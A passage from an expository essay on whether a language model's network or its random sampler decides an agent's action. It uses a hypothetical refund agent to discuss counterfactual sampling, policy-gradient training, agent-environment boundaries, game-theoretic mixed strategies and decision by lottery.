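Their most practical result was finding a bias that didn't show up in median incomes. One model invented census records in which the medians for men and women were the same. But when the researchers switched a person's sex and kept the random noise the same, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

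Ravfogel and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, applied the Gumbel-max method to texts whose noise nobody had recorded. Each known token rules out every combination of noise values that would have produced a different token, so their algorithm samples from the remaining combinations. They tested it on a version of GPT-2 that they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome, generating counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions moved it to Rome, and unrelated details also changed, such as a founding date that went from 1308 to 1108.

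The choice of sampler matters a great deal here. If the manager knows only that the agent asked, and not which random numbers it used, the same probabilities support four different answers about the receipt:

| Method | "refund" | "ask" | "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number held fixed; list order refund, ask, escalate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One number held fixed; list order refund, escalate, ask | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
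| Gumbel noise held fixed | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| New run with a receipt | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Rerunning the agent can't show which row is right, because all the samplers produce any given action equally often. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel row by appealing to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins. They show that if a sampler works this way and has more than two options, only Gumbel noise yields the softmax probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to work this way. The run with 0.71 used a single number and a list, so it involved no Gumbel noise.

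Agents raise a further difficulty, because the same option number can stand for different actions in different scenes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a counterfactual scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Holding the noise fixed favours option 2 again, so a cautious agent would tend to act recklessly. Pona and colleagues instead keep the action's meaning, which here is caution. This gives more sensible predictions if the agent is cautious. But if it was about equally likely to hide or face the bear, a single choice to hide is poor evidence that it is cautious.

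### Three readings of a language model

Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the last row of the table is right for most purposes. The paper distinguishes three ways to interpret a model, which differ only in how they treat sampling.

On the literal reading, a language model is a deterministic program on a deterministic machine. The description includes the random number generator, the source of its seed and the order of the tokens. In a counterfactual, these details stay the same and the prompt changes.

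On the idealised reading, the next token is random, with the probabilities that the network computes. No hidden cause determines which token is drawn, just as none determines how a perfectly fair coin lands in a probability textbook.

The Gumbel-based reading combines parts of the literal and idealised readings. Like the literal reading, it includes the sampler's workings in the causal model. But Chatzi and colleagues replaced the usual sampler with their own and still described the results as facts about the same language model. Beckers objects that this assumes one can change the sampler without changing the model. The idealised reading permits that assumption but leaves no noise to hold fixed. The literal reading provides something to hold fixed but rules out the assumption, because on that reading a new sampler makes a new model.

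Beckers argues against the literal reading with the example of a model that takes its seed from the time of day. Suppose someone prompts it on Tuesday and then asks what the most likely output would have been for a different prompt. The answer may change completely if they add "and if it had been Wednesday". Any other detail that feeds the random number generator has the same effect, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt.

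On the idealised reading, Beckers proves that the probabilities of what an agent would have done under a different prompt are those of a new run with that prompt. The result relies on a theory of causation from *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024), which drops the usual assumption that each change to the actual world leads to exactly one alternative. In this theory, a run shows only that a certain token followed a certain context. Each token a language model generates depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt gives every later token a new context, and nothing from the original run carries over. The shop can therefore estimate what its agent would have done with a receipt by attaching one and running the agent a hundred times, even on a hosted model whose probabilities and random numbers it can't see.

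Beckers accepts that counterfactual stability is sometimes useful and shows how to add it to the idealised reading as an explicit restriction. The Gumbel method goes further than this restriction. In the receipt example, stability rules nothing out, because "ask" is the action whose probability has shrunk the most. The restricted answer is therefore still 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, whereas Gumbel noise raises "ask" to 0.40. In an extreme case, a model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability whatever the prompt. Stability then requires the same output after any change of prompt, while a new run would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it.

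The idealised reading is also awkward because a trivial change to the customer's message can greatly change the chance that the agent would have asked. The agent would certainly have asked if the message were unchanged, because the theory keeps the actual outcome. If the message contains one extra space that barely affects the probabilities, the chance drops to about 0.30. Holding the noise fixed avoids this jump and fits the intuition that a trivial change should usually leave the outcome the same.

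### Is the sampler part of the model?

Beckers's argument supports the claim that two samplers that produce the same probabilities, such as the Gumbel sampler and a list in any order, are interchangeable on the idealised reading. It does not show that the sampler is irrelevant to what a language model is, which would strengthen the case that the network makes the choice. Beckers counts the sampling process as part of the model and writes that different settings, when they change the probabilities, "effectively correspond to different LLMs". On this view, the refund agent at temperature 0.5 is a different model from the one at temperature 2, though both use the same network.

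The coin example from Simmons shows the same division. When the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, drawing randomly between them came within about 0.01 of a fair coin, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Greedy decoding was off by 0.50. Reversing the order of "Heads" and "Tails" would have changed individual tosses but not how closely the draw matched a fair coin.

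The Tuesday example is also less of a problem for questions about a single run. If the shop logged the number 0.71 and kept the code, it can replay that run with a receipt added and learn that this program, with this number, would have given the refund. The answer would have been different on Wednesday, but the manager asked about Tuesday's run. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers argues that some chance processes have no realistic hidden variable that would make them deterministic. The refund agent does have one, the number in the computer's memory.

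What a model is and what caused one of its actions are separate questions. The idealised reading leaves out how the sampler works but still includes the draw as a chance event. Until the draw happens, the probability of "ask" remains 0.30, and nothing in the network raises it to 1.

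## Does reinforcement learning count the draw as part of the agent?

Beckers counts the sampling process as part of the language model. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has its own definition of an agent. Developers use its methods to train the networks inside language agents.

The definition starts from a loop. The agent faces a situation, called a state, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and finds itself in a new state. A stochastic policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. For the refund agent, the state is the context, and π(ask|s) is 0.30. (Training usually treats every token as an action.)

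The policy is the set of action probabilities, and the action is a sample from them. Researchers write this as a ~ π, which does not specify what takes the sample. The field's standard textbook describes the agent as selecting the action, which requires a draw as well as a policy.

### What training credits

The basic policy-gradient method adjusts the network after each action:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ ln π(a|s)

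Here θ stands for the network's weights, α is the step size and R is the reward. The baseline b is a point of comparison, such as the average reward so far. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the drawn action more likely. The update makes that action more probable if the reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

Suppose the refund agent asks its question, the customer's answer resolves the case, and α(R − b) comes to 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the update act directly on the raw scores. The score of "ask" rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.30), or 0.35. Every other score falls by 0.5 times the action's probability, which is 0.31 for "refund" and 0.04 for "escalate". The probability of "ask" rises from 0.30 to about 0.44, "refund" falls from 0.62 to about 0.48, and "escalate" stays at about 0.08. Real updates are much smaller, and they also affect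 how the agent answers other complaints, because the same weights serve every context.

The random number doesn't appear in the update formula. The agent asked because the number was 0.71, but 0.63 would have led to the same update. Training on the reward for asking changes only the network's probabilities, not the sampler.

The draw still determines which action earns a reward and so which score rises. In principle, training could work without it. Suppose refunding earns 0.6 on average, asking 0.8 and escalating 0.5. The agent's average reward is then 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.652. A trainer who knew these figures could change each action's score by the step size times the action's probability times its average reward minus 0.652. With a step size of 1, the changes are +0.044 for "ask", −0.032 for "refund" and −0.012 for "escalate". Updates from single draws average out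 to these same changes. Trainers use draws because they seldom know what the other actions would have earned.

Language models draw many samples during this kind of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open Chinese model, describes a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. A common version calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that reply's reward. If the refund agent answers one complaint eight times, it might produce five refunds, two questions and one escalation. If the questions each earn a reward of 1 and the other replies earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each question then has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the other replies has an advantage of −0.25.

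All eight replies start from the same context and the same network, so every difference between them began with a draw. Greedy decoding would produce eight identical replies, each with an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

### Which probabilities make up the policy?

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the sampler draws from the same probabilities that the update uses. The software that generates replies often applies a temperature or a top-p cut that the training calculation leaves out. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) analyze the effects of this mismatch in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*.

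In the refund example, a top-p cut of 0.9 makes the sampler draw "refund" with probability 0.67 and "ask" with probability 0.33, while the update still uses the network's probabilities of 0.62 for "refund", 0.30 for "ask" and 0.08 for "escalate". Suppose every action has an advantage of 1. The score changes would cancel out on average without the cut, but with it each score moves in proportion to the sampler's probability minus the network's: +0.05 for "refund", +0.03 for "ask" and −0.08 for "escalate". The agent becomes less likely to escalate even though it never tried escalating. If every action has an advantage of −1, the scores move the other way.

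Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that this holds for small steps with any sampler that favours likely tokens more than the network does. A constant positive advantage lowers the entropy, and a constant negative one raises it. Advantages within a group add up to zero, but longer replies contain more tokens, so the average over tokens can be positive or negative.

They tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, varying only how they treated replies that ran past the length limit. With a cut in the sampler, leaving these replies out of training lowered the entropy, and counting them as failures raised it. Without a cut, they couldn't tell the results apart. On a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy after ten steps was 8.8 percentage points higher when the training calculation also applied the sampler's cut than when it ignored the cut.

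*Stale but Stable* (2026) removed the mismatch by changing the sampling instead, generating replies at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens.

Both remedies treat the sampler's settings, such as the temperature and the cuts, as part of the policy because these settings change how likely each action is. This fits Beckers's view of the settings. Neither remedy includes the random number, 0.71, which only selects an action from the policy.

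Even with matching settings, the engine that generates text and the engine that trains the network may assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two. They agreed closely early in training, but the gap widened as the policy sharpened. For some tokens, one engine gave a probability close to 1 and the other did not.

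### When does an agent need to act at random?

An agent in training has to try different actions to learn what they earn. Once it has learned, it may no longer need randomness. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from the known result that every finite process of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, provided the agent can see the state. Acting at random earns a weighted average of what the individual actions would earn, which can't exceed what the best of them would earn. With the rewards above, the refund agent earns 0.652 by randomising and 0.8 by always asking.

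The result can fail when an agent can't tell two states apart. Singh and colleagues' example has two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. The table shows the totals when R is 1 and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier.

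| How the agent acts | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the same action, which is correct at the start | −8 |
| Takes either action with probability 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternates between the actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Sees the state and always takes the correct action | 10 |

An agent without memory does best here by tossing a fair coin. An agent that remembers its last action can do far better by alternating, which needs no randomness.

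The textbook's short-corridor example gives a case in which the best probability isn't one half. An agent starts in the first of three squares, with the goal just beyond the third, and each step costs 1. "Right" and "left" work normally in the first and third squares, except that "left" in the first square leaves the agent where it is. In the second square they are reversed. All three squares look the same to the agent, so its policy consists of a single number, the probability p of going right. The expected totals from the three squares are:

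v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

Solving these for the first square gives:

v₁ = −2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

A method that takes its preferred action 95% of the time scores about −44 if it prefers right and −82 if it prefers left. Choosing with a fair coin scores −12. The best probability of going right is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which scores about −11.66.

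A network that had learned to go right with probability 0.59 would still need a sampler. Under greedy decoding it would always go right and shuttle between the first two squares forever. The policy succeeds only when something carries out its probabilities, which supports the view that the network and the sampler make the choice together. But no single draw deserves the credit, because training improved the probability and the agent cannot detect whether going right has moved it towards the goal or away from it.

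Memory removes the need for randomness here too. An agent that can count its steps goes right, then left, then right, and scores −3. A language agent would have its earlier moves in its context, so it could do the same.

The refund agent has even less need to randomise. It can't see whether the kettle is broken, but hidden facts alone don't make random action worthwhile. If the agent makes a single decision, the facts it can't see affect only the average reward of each action, and at least one action still has the highest average. In the corridor, randomness helps because the agent keeps returning to situations that look the same. Randomising can also help against opponents who exploit predictable behaviour, a case studied in game theory.

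### Where does the agent end?

Under the textbook's rule, anything an agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, and a person's muscles. The refund agent can't change the random number, 0.71, and a developer or provider sets the temperature, so the rule seems to put both outside the agent. The agent would then be only the network, which outputs a list of three probabilities, and the draw would happen in the environment.

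One objection is that the network can determine the action even though it outputs only a list of probabilities and has no control over the random number. If it gave "ask" a probability of 1, the agent would ask no matter which number was drawn. Training can bring a probability very close to 1 when one action is clearly best.

The textbook also allows the boundary to move with the purpose of the analysis. An engineer can write the refund agent's action as a = f(s, u), a deterministic function of the context s and the random number u. The boundary can then go in at least three places:

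| Inside the boundary | What goes in | What comes out | Random or deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Context | 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 | Deterministic |
| Network and sampler, but not the random number generator | Context and 0.71 | "ask" | Deterministic |
| Network, sampler and generator | Context | "ask", with probability 0.30 | Random, unless the description includes the generator's state |

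The customer gets the same question in all three cases.

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, showed that the randomness can be moved even further away. In a simulated environment, a program often uses random numbers to decide what happens next, much as the sampler does. They put an endless list of these numbers into the starting state. Each step uses the next number on the list, so everything after the start is deterministic.

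To an observer who sees only the original part of the state, the new process looks exactly like the old one, and every policy has the same expected reward in both. Researchers can then compare policies under the same luck by testing them on the same lists of numbers. Ng and Jordan used the method on a simulated bicycle and note that it extends to policies that are themselves random. For the refund agent, this would mean writing down 0.71 before the customer complained. All the chance would then lie in the starting conditions, and the agent would behave exactly as before.

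However, the agent must not see the list of random numbers. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that if the state includes all of them, the optimal policy is that of an agent that foresees every chance event. No realistic agent could match it. Moving the boundary between agent and environment doesn't change how a given program behaves, but it can change which policy counts as optimal.

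Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment can even change whether a program's predictions are correct. In Jiang's simplest example, two situations are equally likely, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. A program predicts 0.5 in both. If the agent's input includes the difference between the situations, both predictions are wrong by 0.5. If an earlier processing step removes that difference and we count the step as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. A standard formula guarantees the program a reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first. Jiang concludes that the boundary is a subjective choice, though the expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of a task doesn't depend on it.

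In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this conclusion to agency. They take four conditions from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking any of the four first requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. Citing Jiang, they note that the boundary of a learning program could include the random number generator and the whole network, or only the network's last few layers.

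The condition about the source of action is the most relevant to the refund agent. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues apply this test using a method for finding agents in causal models, and the method's results depend on which variables the model includes. If a model of the shop contains only the context and the action, the agent appears to be the source of the question. If the model also includes the random number as a separate outside cause, the question comes partly from outside the agent.

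If the boundary between agent and environment is a convention, reinforcement learning can't establish that the draw belongs to the agent. Whether the network chooses alone or together with the sampler would then be partly a question of where to put that boundary. This does little to support the view that the sampler chooses alone, because reward would never change an agent that consisted only of the sampler.

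But there can be good reasons to prefer one boundary over another, even if none is required. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they also suggest that people might choose a frame for how well it explains or predicts. The customer receives a refund or a question, not a list of probabilities, and rewards depend on what she receives. A manager who wants to assess the agent's actions therefore has good reason to include the sampler, while an engineer who wants to know what training changed can leave it out.

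### Forecasts and policies

We have so far treated the network's 0.62 as part of a policy, but it may have begun as a forecast. Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose that text included the shop's old chat logs, and that human employees in similar cases gave a refund 62% of the time, asked a question 30% and escalated 8%. The network's probabilities would then be an accurate forecast of what an employee would do.

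The pretraining update is much like the policy gradient. The score of the token that comes next in the text rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. The refund agent's scores changed in the same way after it asked its question. But in pretraining a person wrote the token, and each token normally counts equally. In reinforcement learning the sampler drew the token, and the reward determines how far and in which direction the scores move.

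The two kinds of training also lead to different probabilities. On average, pretraining moves each score by the token's frequency in the text minus its current probability, so it stops changing 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 once they match the logs. Reinforcement learning would keep changing them. If asking gets a reward of 0.8 and refunding gets 0.6, enough training raises the probability of "ask" close to 1, however often the employees gave refunds.

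This matters because a forecast isn't a decision. An employee can predict that a colleague will give a refund without deciding to give one herself. If the refund agent ran on a network that had only been pretrained, its sampler would turn a forecast about employees into a payment by the shop. The person who connected the sampler to the payment system would have a better claim than the network to have decided something.

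Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probabilities according to what happened when the agent acted on them, so 0.62 becomes the rate at which the agent takes an action, and we can ask whether that rate is good as well as accurate. That is a better reason to call the probabilities a decision, but it does not apply equally in every case. The rewarded tasks may never have included a damaged kettle, in which case the 0.62 could be largely left over from pretraining. If they did include one, training would have favoured the action with the highest average reward, and the remaining 0.38 may only mean that training stopped early or that the actions earned about the same reward.

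In the corridor, by contrast, the agent earns the most reward by going right with a probability of 0.59, because a higher or lower probability would make it take more steps on average. This kind of probability has the best claim to being called a decision to act at random. But the figure came from training, and an agent can act on it without being able to set a different one when asked.

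## When a person leaves a decision to chance, whose decision is it?

People also sometimes leave part of a decision to chance. A footballer may vary the direction of penalty kicks so that goalkeepers can't predict them, and a judge in New York once used a coin toss to set a jail sentence. It is easier to tell what a person decided and what they left to chance in these cases than it is for the refund agent.

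In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's possible moves. A player with a pure strategy always makes the same move in a given situation.

### The penalty kick

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) discusses a simplified penalty kick. The kicker and the goalkeeper each go left or right, from the kicker's point of view, at the same moment. The kicker scores if they go different ways; otherwise, the goalkeeper saves the shot.

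Suppose the goalkeeper dives left with probability q. A shot to the left then scores with probability 1 − q, and a shot to the right with probability q. If q is above 0.5, the kicker should always shoot right. But then the goalkeeper should always dive right, which gives the kicker a reason to shoot left. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is for each player to go left with probability 0.5.

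Equilibrium odds aren't always even. Suppose the kicker's left-sided shot is so strong that it scores 40% of the time even when the goalkeeper dives the right way. If the goalkeeper dives left with probability q, a shot to the left scores with probability 1 − 0.6q and a shot to the right scores with probability q. The two are equal when q is 0.625, and the same calculation from the goalkeeper's side shows that the kicker shoots left 62.5% of the time at equilibrium. A kicker who used even odds would do worse, because the goalkeeper could always dive right and save half the shots.

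In the version with even odds, the kicker could glance at a clock before the run-up and shoot left on an even second. The kicker has chosen the odds and a way to produce them, but hasn't chosen left over right. If a teammate asks why the ball went left, the kicker can explain why left had a chance of one half, but beyond that can say only that the clock showed an even second.

### Does either player really randomise?

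The clock illustrates the most literal reading of a mixed strategy, in which players use a random device. The refund agent's mechanism fits this reading, because it has odds and a sampler that draws according to them. But the kicker adopts the odds to keep an opponent guessing. Nobody set the refund agent's probability at 0.62 for that purpose, and most customers with a broken kettle aren't opponents.

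*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes another reading, which is close to a consensus among game theorists who study players' beliefs. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger write that "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". On this reading, the kicker has already settled on a side, and the probability of 0.5 describes the goalkeeper's uncertainty about which side.

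Part of the refund agent fits this description. If the generator's state is fixed and its next number is 0.71, the agent will ask its question, and 0.30 describes what someone who can't see the number should expect. But Aumann and Brandenburger's kicker knows which way the ball will go, whereas the refund agent's network, like the goalkeeper, has only the odds until after the draw.

John Harsanyi, another game theorist, suggested that players might act on small private reasons that look random from outside. Zollman works through the argument for a coin-matching game, and it also applies to the penalty kick. Suppose the kicker's ankle feels slightly different each day, so that shooting left is worth up to 0.02 goals more or less than usual, with every value in that range equally likely. The goalkeeper has a similar daily inclination, and neither player can detect the other's.

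If the goalkeeper dives left half the time, both shots score equally often, so the kicker's ankle gives the kicker a definite reason to shoot one way. The goalkeeper doesn't know about the ankle and faces a kicker who shoots left half the time, so the goalkeeper dives whichever way they are inclined to, and neither player tosses a coin. Harsanyi showed that in most games the players' behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium in this way as the private differences shrink towards zero.

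Like the kicker's ankle, the refund agent's random number is a hidden factor that determines the action. The resemblance is closest with the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to each action's score and picks the action with the highest total. But the kicker cares about the ankle and can give it as a reason for shooting left, whereas the random number has no bearing on whether a customer should get a refund.

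Players can sometimes use information they already have to get the benefit of randomising. Zollman describes a simplified poker game based on a 1949 paper by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. Each player puts $1 into the pot. The bettor has a hidden number between 0 and 1, the responder's number is face up, and the higher number wins. The bettor can bet $2 or nothing, and the responder can match a bet or give up the pot.

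If the responder's number is 0.5, the bettor should bet with every winning number and bluff with half of the losing ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, which makes matching the bet and giving up equally good for the responder. The bettor could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever the hidden number is below 0.25 works just as well. The bettor can follow this fixed rule because the deal supplies the randomness.

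A refund agent with greedy decoding could do something similar with order numbers. Suppose its network ranked "refund" first for order numbers ending in 00 to 61, "ask" for 62 to 91 and "escalate" for 92 to 99. If order numbers were evenly spread, the shop would see the familiar 62 refunds, 30 questions and 8 escalations in every 100 cases, though the sampler would make no random draw. If two customers were treated differently, the manager could trace the difference entirely to how the network responded to their order numbers.

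### A random plan or a random step

In a game with several moves, a player can randomise in two ways. They can draw a complete plan at the start, with an instruction for every situation that might come up, or make a fresh draw at each move. Kuhn's theorem, proved by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, applies to players who remember everything they have seen and done. For every way of randomising by one method, such a player has a way of randomising by the other that gives each outcome the same probability.

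Fixing a seed before the run corresponds to drawing a plan at random before a game starts. Given the weights and settings, the seed determines the program's output in every possible context, so it selects one deterministic agent from many. Drawing a fresh random number for each token corresponds to randomising during the game.

The two-step refund agent provides a small example. The first random number settles whether it writes "The policy covers this" (0.55) or "The damage is unproven" (0.45), and the chance of a refund is then 0.98 or 0.05. If "refund" comes first in the list, the second number contains an instruction for either phrase:

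| Second random number | After "The policy covers this" | After "The damage is unproven" | Share of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | refund | refund | 5% |
| 0.05 to 0.98 | refund | no refund | 93% |
| Above 0.98 | no refund | no refund | 2% |

Pairing each row with each opening phrase makes six deterministic agents. A seed picked at random gives a refund with probability 0.55 × (0.05 + 0.93) + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.56. Sampling token by token gives the same probability.

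Using a fixed seed and drawing fresh random numbers differ in when chance enters. If an engineer picks the seed on Monday, the agent's answer to a given complaint on Tuesday is already settled. With fresh numbers, the answer is settled during the conversation. The customer can't detect the difference, and the network computes the same probabilities from the same contexts either way. Anyone who thinks the agent chooses in one case but not the other has to base that distinction on something other than its behaviour or its network.

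The theorem depends on memory. Zollman retells a story by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about a professor who has to turn off the road after the second of two identical barns. When she reaches a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0, and driving past both turnings is worth 1. A fixed plan must give the same instruction at both barns, so it earns 0 or 1, and a random choice between such plans can't earn more than 1. Turning with probability p at each barn earns 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² on average, which is highest, at 9/8, when p is 1/4.

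A language agent with its full history in context doesn't have this problem. The context grows with every token, so it never repeats within a run, and Kuhn's theorem applies. But some programs drop old messages to save space, so the network could receive the same input at two different moments, just as the professor sees identical barns. Greedy decoding would make the agent act the same way both times, but with random draws it could act differently, even from a fixed seed, because the generator's state changes between draws. That state would then replace a little of the memory lost from the context.

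### When does it help to randomise?

Outside games, standard decision theory gives little reason to randomise. As with the refund agent's rewards, choosing randomly among actions can't do better on average than taking the best one. Icard calls this the Bayesian argument, because it applies to anyone who can put a probability on each possible state of the world. A kicker who believes that the goalkeeper will dive left with probability 0.6 should shoot right and expect to score 60% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose the side would lower that to 50%.

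One of the two exceptions Icard allows is when a person can't think any further and the best-looking option happens to involve chance. A kicker who can't work out what a cleverer goalkeeper will do may settle for flipping a coin, because it guarantees an even chance. More thought might have produced a better choice, but the kicker has run out of time.

The other exception is limited memory, which matters even to an agent that can work out the best course of action effortlessly. In Icard's example, an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin and has to identify which of two kinds it is. One kind lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%, and both are equally likely at the start. The agent has only two memory states, which are also its two possible answers, "99" and "90".

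Without randomness, the best the agent can do is start at "99", switch to "90" at the first tails and stay there. After 100 tosses, a 90% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once, so the agent has the right answer. With a 99% coin, the probability of no tails is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent is right 68% of the time on average. This falls to 57% after 200 tosses and almost to 50% after 500, because even a 99% coin lands tails eventually.

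To do better, the agent needs a way back to "99". It can't go back at every heads, because both coins usually land heads, and it has no spare states for counting them. So it goes back with a probability of about 0.0335 each time it sees heads. With a 99% coin, it leaves "99" on 1% of tosses and leaves "90" on 0.99 × 0.0335, or about 3.3%. In the long run it spends 3.3 / (3.3 + 1), or about 77%, of its time at the right answer. The same is true with a 90% coin. The random step roughly replaces a counter, which would need more memory.

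Icard also gives the more ordinary case of a driver who will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. A ticket costs 20, and stopping k times costs 1.1ᵏ in total because the wear on the car gets worse with each stop. The driver's best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember the earlier signs has to follow the same rule at every sign. For that driver, skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 70 for never stopping.

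A customer-service agent may well be in this driver's position, since each conversation can start without any record of the others. Suppose the shop wants a human employee to check about 8% of complaints. The agent can't escalate every twelfth complaint because it can't see its other conversations, but it can escalate each one with probability 0.08. The random draw would then carry out the shop's policy. Greedy decoding would defeat that policy because it would never escalate a complaint.

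### What does a person give up by tossing a coin?

According to Icard, someone who makes an action depend on a random device gives up at least some authority over that action, and perhaps some responsibility for it. This can be an advantage. If two people have equal claims to something, a lottery is fair partly because the decider's motives can't influence the result.

The kicker with the clock gives up control over whether to kick left or right, but still sets the odds. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, questions whether people who toss coins lose much control. They decide whether to toss and what each side means, and they can adjust the odds, for example by acting only if the coin lands heads three times in a row. In the film *The Dark Knight*, the villain Harvey Dent tosses a coin to decide whether to kill people, and viewers blame him rather than the coin.

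Shao accepts that tossing a coin can weaken the feeling of control, and sees a benefit in that. Suppose a diner faces two restaurants, one worth 10 and the other 5, and can't remember which is which. Either choice is worth 7.5 on average, minus the regret the diner can expect to feel after choosing badly. If people regret a bad result less when a coin produced it, tossing the coin is better.

Zollman is more doubtful about leaving decisions to chance, and defines a mixed strategy as a choice to be less certain about one's own action than one could have been. The problem is that someone who prefers the toss to one of its possible results will be unhappy when that result comes up. For example, a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may toss a coin to treat them equally. Once the coin lands, the children are no longer in equal positions, and the child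 who lost can ask him to toss again.

The professor runs into the same difficulty at the barn. If she follows her plan of turning with probability 1/4, the chance that she is at the second barn is 3/7. Turning at once would be worth 9/7 to her, more than the 9/8 she expected from the plan. But if she always reasoned this way, she would always turn at the first barn and get lost.

Zollman adds that randomising is often useful because of how it affects other people's beliefs. A kicker who knew exactly where the ball would go would do just as well, as long as the goalkeeper couldn't predict it. The poker player in Bellman and Blackwell's game and the kicker with the private ankle both achieve this. Zollman thinks the professor's story is perhaps the strongest case for real randomising.

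By Zollman's definition, the refund agent's network doesn't adopt a mixed strategy just by producing odds, because although it leaves the next token open, it doesn't reject an available way to make the choice certain. If anyone rejected certainty, it was the developer or provider who set up random draws when greedy decoding was available.

### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

In their 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of settling on an option. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent, as with a row of identical soup cans. Picking can also make sense when the options differ greatly but nobody can tell which is better, as with two closed doors. Someone booking a hotel may also pick one to avoid comparing them all.

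If the refund agent gave "refund" and "ask" a probability of 0.5 each, its draw would look much like picking. With 0.62 for "refund" and 0.30 for "ask", the draw doesn't fit picking or choosing well. If the probabilities reflect the reasons for each action, the reasons for "refund" are better, whereas someone who was picking would see no difference between the two. Someone who was choosing would take "refund", but the draw can still select "ask".

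A weighted lottery is a closer match to token sampling. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) describes how West German medical schools gave applicants points and then admitted them by lottery, with each applicant's chance proportional to their points. Suppose applicants with 62, 30 and 8 points compete for one place, and the applicant with 30 wins. The school can defend the points and the use of a lottery, but it has no reason to offer for preferring the winner to the applicant with 62.

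Elster follows Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lotteries in 1619, in describing a lottery as a deliberate choice to let something undeliberate decide. Someone must also match the possible results with the options, such as heads with the left-hand path through a forest and tails with the right-hand one. Another lottery could settle the matching, but its results would need to be matched too, so at some stage somebody just has to pick.

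For the refund agent, both of these steps take place outside the network. The developer or provider decides that the program will draw at random, and the order of the token list determines that a draw of 0.71 selects "ask". This is the same arbitrary order that caused trouble for counterfactuals, and it plays the role of assigning an option to each side of the coin.

Elster also explains why the people involved in a lottery shouldn't be able to predict or influence it. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had his horse meet a mare there beforehand, and won. The refund agent's network couldn't rig its draw like this, because the random number isn't part of its input.

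### The judge's coin

Judge Alan Friess had to sentence a repeat offender in a pickpocketing case in New York. Time magazine reported that he offered the defendant a coin toss, with heads for 30 days in jail and tails for 20. The coin came up tails. According to Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, the judge was censured. His critics complained about the process, which they said had "offended this society's commitment to rationality", but didn't claim that the sentence was wrong.

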